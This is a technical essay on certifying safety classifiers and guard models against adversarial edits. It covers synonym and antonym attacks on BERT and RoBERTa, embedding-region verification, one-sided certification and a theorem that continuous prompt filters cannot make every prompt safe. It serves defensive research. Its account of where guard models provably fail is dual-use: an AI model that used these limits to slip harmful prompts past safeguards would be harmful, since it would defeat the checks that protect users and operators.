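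This training makes a classifier's probability change sharply in places where a strict per-word limit would keep it nearly constant. If two requests with opposite labels differ by one word, a limit of 0.1 per word keeps their probabilities within 0.1 of each other, so the classifier must get at least one of them badly wrong.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to this kind of failure in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that networks are insensitive to some changes that matter, in addition to the sensitivity to irrelevant changes that adversarial examples show. On both handwritten digits and ImageNet, they could alter the class-defining content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

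Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for robustness can make this worse. One of the digit classifiers they examined was proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. They altered 100 test images within this limit by moving each one towards a similar-looking image of another digit, and asked people to label the results. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with the people on 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%.

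The proof is correct, but it guarantees the same label throughout a region that includes images of other digits. An ordinary network did better on such images than any of the five robust models that Tramèr and colleagues tested. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on automatically altered images, counting only those that people gave a new label.

| Change to the image | Ordinary network | Five robust models |
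|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

These results also support the concern that the gaps between images measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* are weak evidence about the true classes. Regions of radius 0.3 around training digits with different labels don't overlap. But when Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered images by up to 0.3, at least 70% of people agreed on a digit other than the original label for 21% of the altered images.

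A smaller radius works only if the metric treats changes that preserve meaning as smaller than changes that alter it. As the guard models' refusals showed, a faithful paraphrase can be further from the original than a text with the opposite meaning, so any radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the opposite text. Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change of 19 in Euclidean distance can either replace a goldfinch with a pineapple or add noise that nobody can see.

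*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) reports a similar trade-off in text. The paper's experiments trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack replaces any number of words with synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same.

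| Model | Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | Random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | Random synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

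Training on random synonyms also made the models ignore some changes of meaning. The balanced method moves a sentence's internal representation closer to those of its synonym versions and further from those of its antonym versions. This greatly reduced successful antonym attacks but lost most of the protection against synonyms, with about 3 of the 21 percentage points remaining for RoBERTa.

Some of the antonym attacks counted as successful are not real errors, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. The evidence is also indirect for safety classifiers. Chen, Ji and Evans tried a dataset of toxic comments but left it out of their results because adding toxic words already fooled the available models almost every time, leaving hardly any sensitivity to lose.

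### Measuring distance by meaning

If edit distance and pixel distance are bad at ranking changes, we could try a metric that measures meaning instead. Tramèr and colleagues call a metric aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. They prove that building such a metric is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Suppose we had an aligned metric for requests. We could build a perfect classifier by picking one harmful and one harmless request, then giving any new request the label of the nearer one. That label would always be right by the definition of alignment. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned metric, in which two texts are at distance 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. A Lipschitz condition under this metric would require the probability to depend only on the true label, which is what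 we wanted the classifier to determine.

However, a certificate needs less than alignment. A radius of ε causes no errors around correctly labeled texts as long as no harmful text lies within ε of a harmless one. If we link every pair of texts at most ε apart under such a metric, the texts fall into groups whose members all have the same true label. Someone still has to label each group, but the designer of the metric has already made part of the judgement by deciding which texts belong together. Dwork and colleagues faced this difficulty with fairness, which is why they wanted the metric to be public and open to revision.

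Researchers often use distance between embeddings as a substitute for difference in meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examine how well regions of an embedding space match the sentences they are meant to represent. In one of their examples, a chatbot has to recognize when a user asks whether it is human. A region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" might also contain "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A language model produced the second sentence as a rephrasing of the first, but the second doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. A proof that the classifier gives the whole region the first sentence's correct label would therefore also prove that it mislabels the second.

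Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues found that small balls around sentences are easy to verify but contain few other sentences, and that enlarging the balls to include more makes verification harder. They got better results by embedding a sentence together with several rewordings and drawing a tight box around them. Training the network against attacks inside these boxes also made it easier to verify. But a box can include sentences from the wrong class, so they recommend reporting how often this happens alongside the share of regions verified.

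### Protecting only one direction

An operator may not need to protect every label. Someone who writes a spam email wants the filter to classify it as harmless, not to classify harmless email as spam. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) therefore certify only one "sensitive" class, such as spam or malware, while trying to keep accuracy high on the other.

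Requiring smoothness only around harmful inputs is no easier if the same radius has to hold for every input. If no text labeled "harmful" has one labeled "harmless" within δ, then no text labeled "harmless" has one labeled "harmful" within δ. The one-sided requirement is easier only when each harmful input has its own radius and harmless inputs need none.

Requiring smoothness only around harmful requests also makes excessive invariance less dangerous. If a certified region around a harmful request includes harmless texts, the operator blocks them unnecessarily, but that error lets nothing harmful through. Around a harmless request, the classifier can still change its decision when a single word changes.

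The method of Pfrommer and colleagues uses a convex function g, one whose graph never falls below any of its tangents. A simple function φ first converts the input x into features, and the classifier labels x "harmful" if g(φ(x)) is positive. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of φ and G the size of the slope of g at φ(x). The tangent at φ(x) then gives

g(φ(x′)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − G · C · d(x, x′),

so the label can't change within a radius of

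r = g(φ(x)) / (C · G).

For example, let φ(x) = x and g(x) = x² − 1, so inputs above 1 or below −1 are harmful. At x = 3, g is 8 and its slope is 6, which gives a radius of 8/6 ≈ 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. The slope of g has no upper limit, so no global Lipschitz constant exists, but the certificate needs only the slope at x. The tangent gives no certificate for harmless inputs, because it bounds g from below but not from above.

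A network computes a convex function if it uses ReLU units and has no negative weights after the first layer. If such a network took the raw pixels as its only input, the harmless inputs would have to form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Pfrommer and colleagues allow other shapes by giving the network features such as the absolute difference between each pixel and the average for its colour.

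They tested the method on malware files and three pairs of similar image classes, such as cats and dogs. With distance measured as the sum of all changes, its certified radii were similar to or larger than those of other methods on every dataset. In Euclidean and largest-coordinate distance, the radii were comparable but not the best. Certifying a malware file took 0.003 seconds, compared with about 112 seconds for smoothing with Gaussian noise.

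The malware radii were about 100 times larger than with random smoothing. A radius of r means that an attacker cannot make the file look harmless by changing any r bytes. But Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that this has much practical value yet, because just reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes. Paraphrasing raises the same difficulty for text.

The convex shape also limits accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues show that a convex classifier can separate all the cats from the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set, but the one they trained without extra features classified only 73.4% of those images correctly. An operator can lower the threshold to enlarge the radii for the sensitive class, but this reduces accuracy on the other class, as the buffer does.

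### Can a continuous filter make every prompt safe?

Instead of blocking a harmful prompt, a filter can rewrite it before a language model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters that do this continuously. Let f(x) measure how far the model's response to prompt x departs from the intended behaviour, and call x safe if f(x) < τ. The filter D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x). Their theorem says that D can't have all three of these properties:

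- It is continuous, so nearly identical prompts get nearly identical rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output strictly safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and that the space of prompts is connected. (It also makes the mild technical assumption that any two prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.) Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. It has five steps:

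1. If D leaves a sequence of prompts unchanged and they approach a limit, then D leaves the limit unchanged too, because D is continuous.
2. D leaves all safe prompts unchanged, so it also leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged.
3. The safe region is open because f is continuous. In a connected space, an open region that is neither empty nor the whole space can't contain all its limits. Some limit z of safe prompts is therefore not safe itself.
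4. As a limit of safe prompts, z has f(z) ≤ τ. Since z isn't safe, f(z) ≥ τ. So f(z) = τ.
5. D leaves z unchanged, so f(D(z)) = τ, which is not strictly safe.

If f and D are also Lipschitz, with constants L and K, the filter can't do much for prompts near z. The distance from D(x) to z is at most K · d(x, z), because D(z) = z. Therefore

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK · d(x, z).

With L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt at distance 0.1 from z still has a value of at least τ − 0.2 after rewriting. This inequality has the same form as the one for the buffer, but here smoothness is a disadvantage for the operator because it limits how much safer the filter can make a prompt.

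The main theorem depends on requiring every filtered prompt to score strictly below the threshold τ. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never lets f exceed 0.5. It fails the requirement only because some outputs are exactly at the threshold. An operator can avoid the problem by setting τ a little below the level that causes harm, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold at which the model's behaviour is still benign.

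They also prove that some prompts stay above τ if f rises from z in some direction at a rate greater than ℓ(K + 1), where ℓ is the largest rate at which f changes between a prompt and its rewrite. This condition depends on the filter. If the filter's rewrites reach the maximum rate, ℓ = L, the condition can't hold, because f never rises faster than L.

### Does the theorem apply to real guard models?

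Prompts are discrete, so the space of actual texts isn't connected. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A filter that turns both into the safe one has all three properties. The same construction works for texts under edit distance, where every function is continuous because different texts are always at least one edit apart.

They respond that any finite set of measurements can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, to which the theorem applies. The *discrete to continuous* page of their project website gives an example with four prompts, whose values are 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.5. A continuous extension has to pass through 0.5 somewhere, but it may do so only at points that don't correspond to any text, in which case the failure that the theorem guarantees doesn't occur at any prompt a user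 could type.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a result for finite sets of prompts. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is because the rewrite D(u) of an unsafe prompt u is safe, so the filter leaves D(u) unchanged, and both u and D(u) end up as D(u). We would want a filter to do this with a harmful request. The main practical consequence is that any system that looks for attacks has to examine the original prompts, because the rewritten ones no longer show which requests were harmful.

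The Lipschitz bound has a counterpart for real texts. For any safe prompt x and any other prompt u, the same argument gives f(D(u)) ≥ f(x) − LK · d(u, x), and it doesn't require a connected space. So if a prompt is near a safe prompt that is close to the threshold, a filter limited to small, gradual changes can't move it far below the threshold.

Most guard models block prompts rather than rewrite them. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that reject inputs, as well as discontinuous filters such as blocklists and discrete classifiers. They show why with a filter that leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and replaces it with 0 at 0.5 and above. This filter preserves every safe prompt and makes every output strictly safe, but it jumps at the threshold. In one of their simulations, 66 cells on a grid of prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo were unsafe, and a discontinuous filter that could move a prompt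 by up to eight cells left none unsafe.

Their website is less clear about where classifiers belong. Under *Formal Framework*, they describe a system as effectively continuous if its classifier outputs a continuous score, but they also list deterministic classifiers among the exclusions. The score and the decision need separate treatment because a guard model's probability can be Lipschitz while its decision to block still jumps at a threshold. The theorem doesn't limit such a system. It gives operators a reason not to require the final action to be continuous, but no reason to reject a smooth probability.
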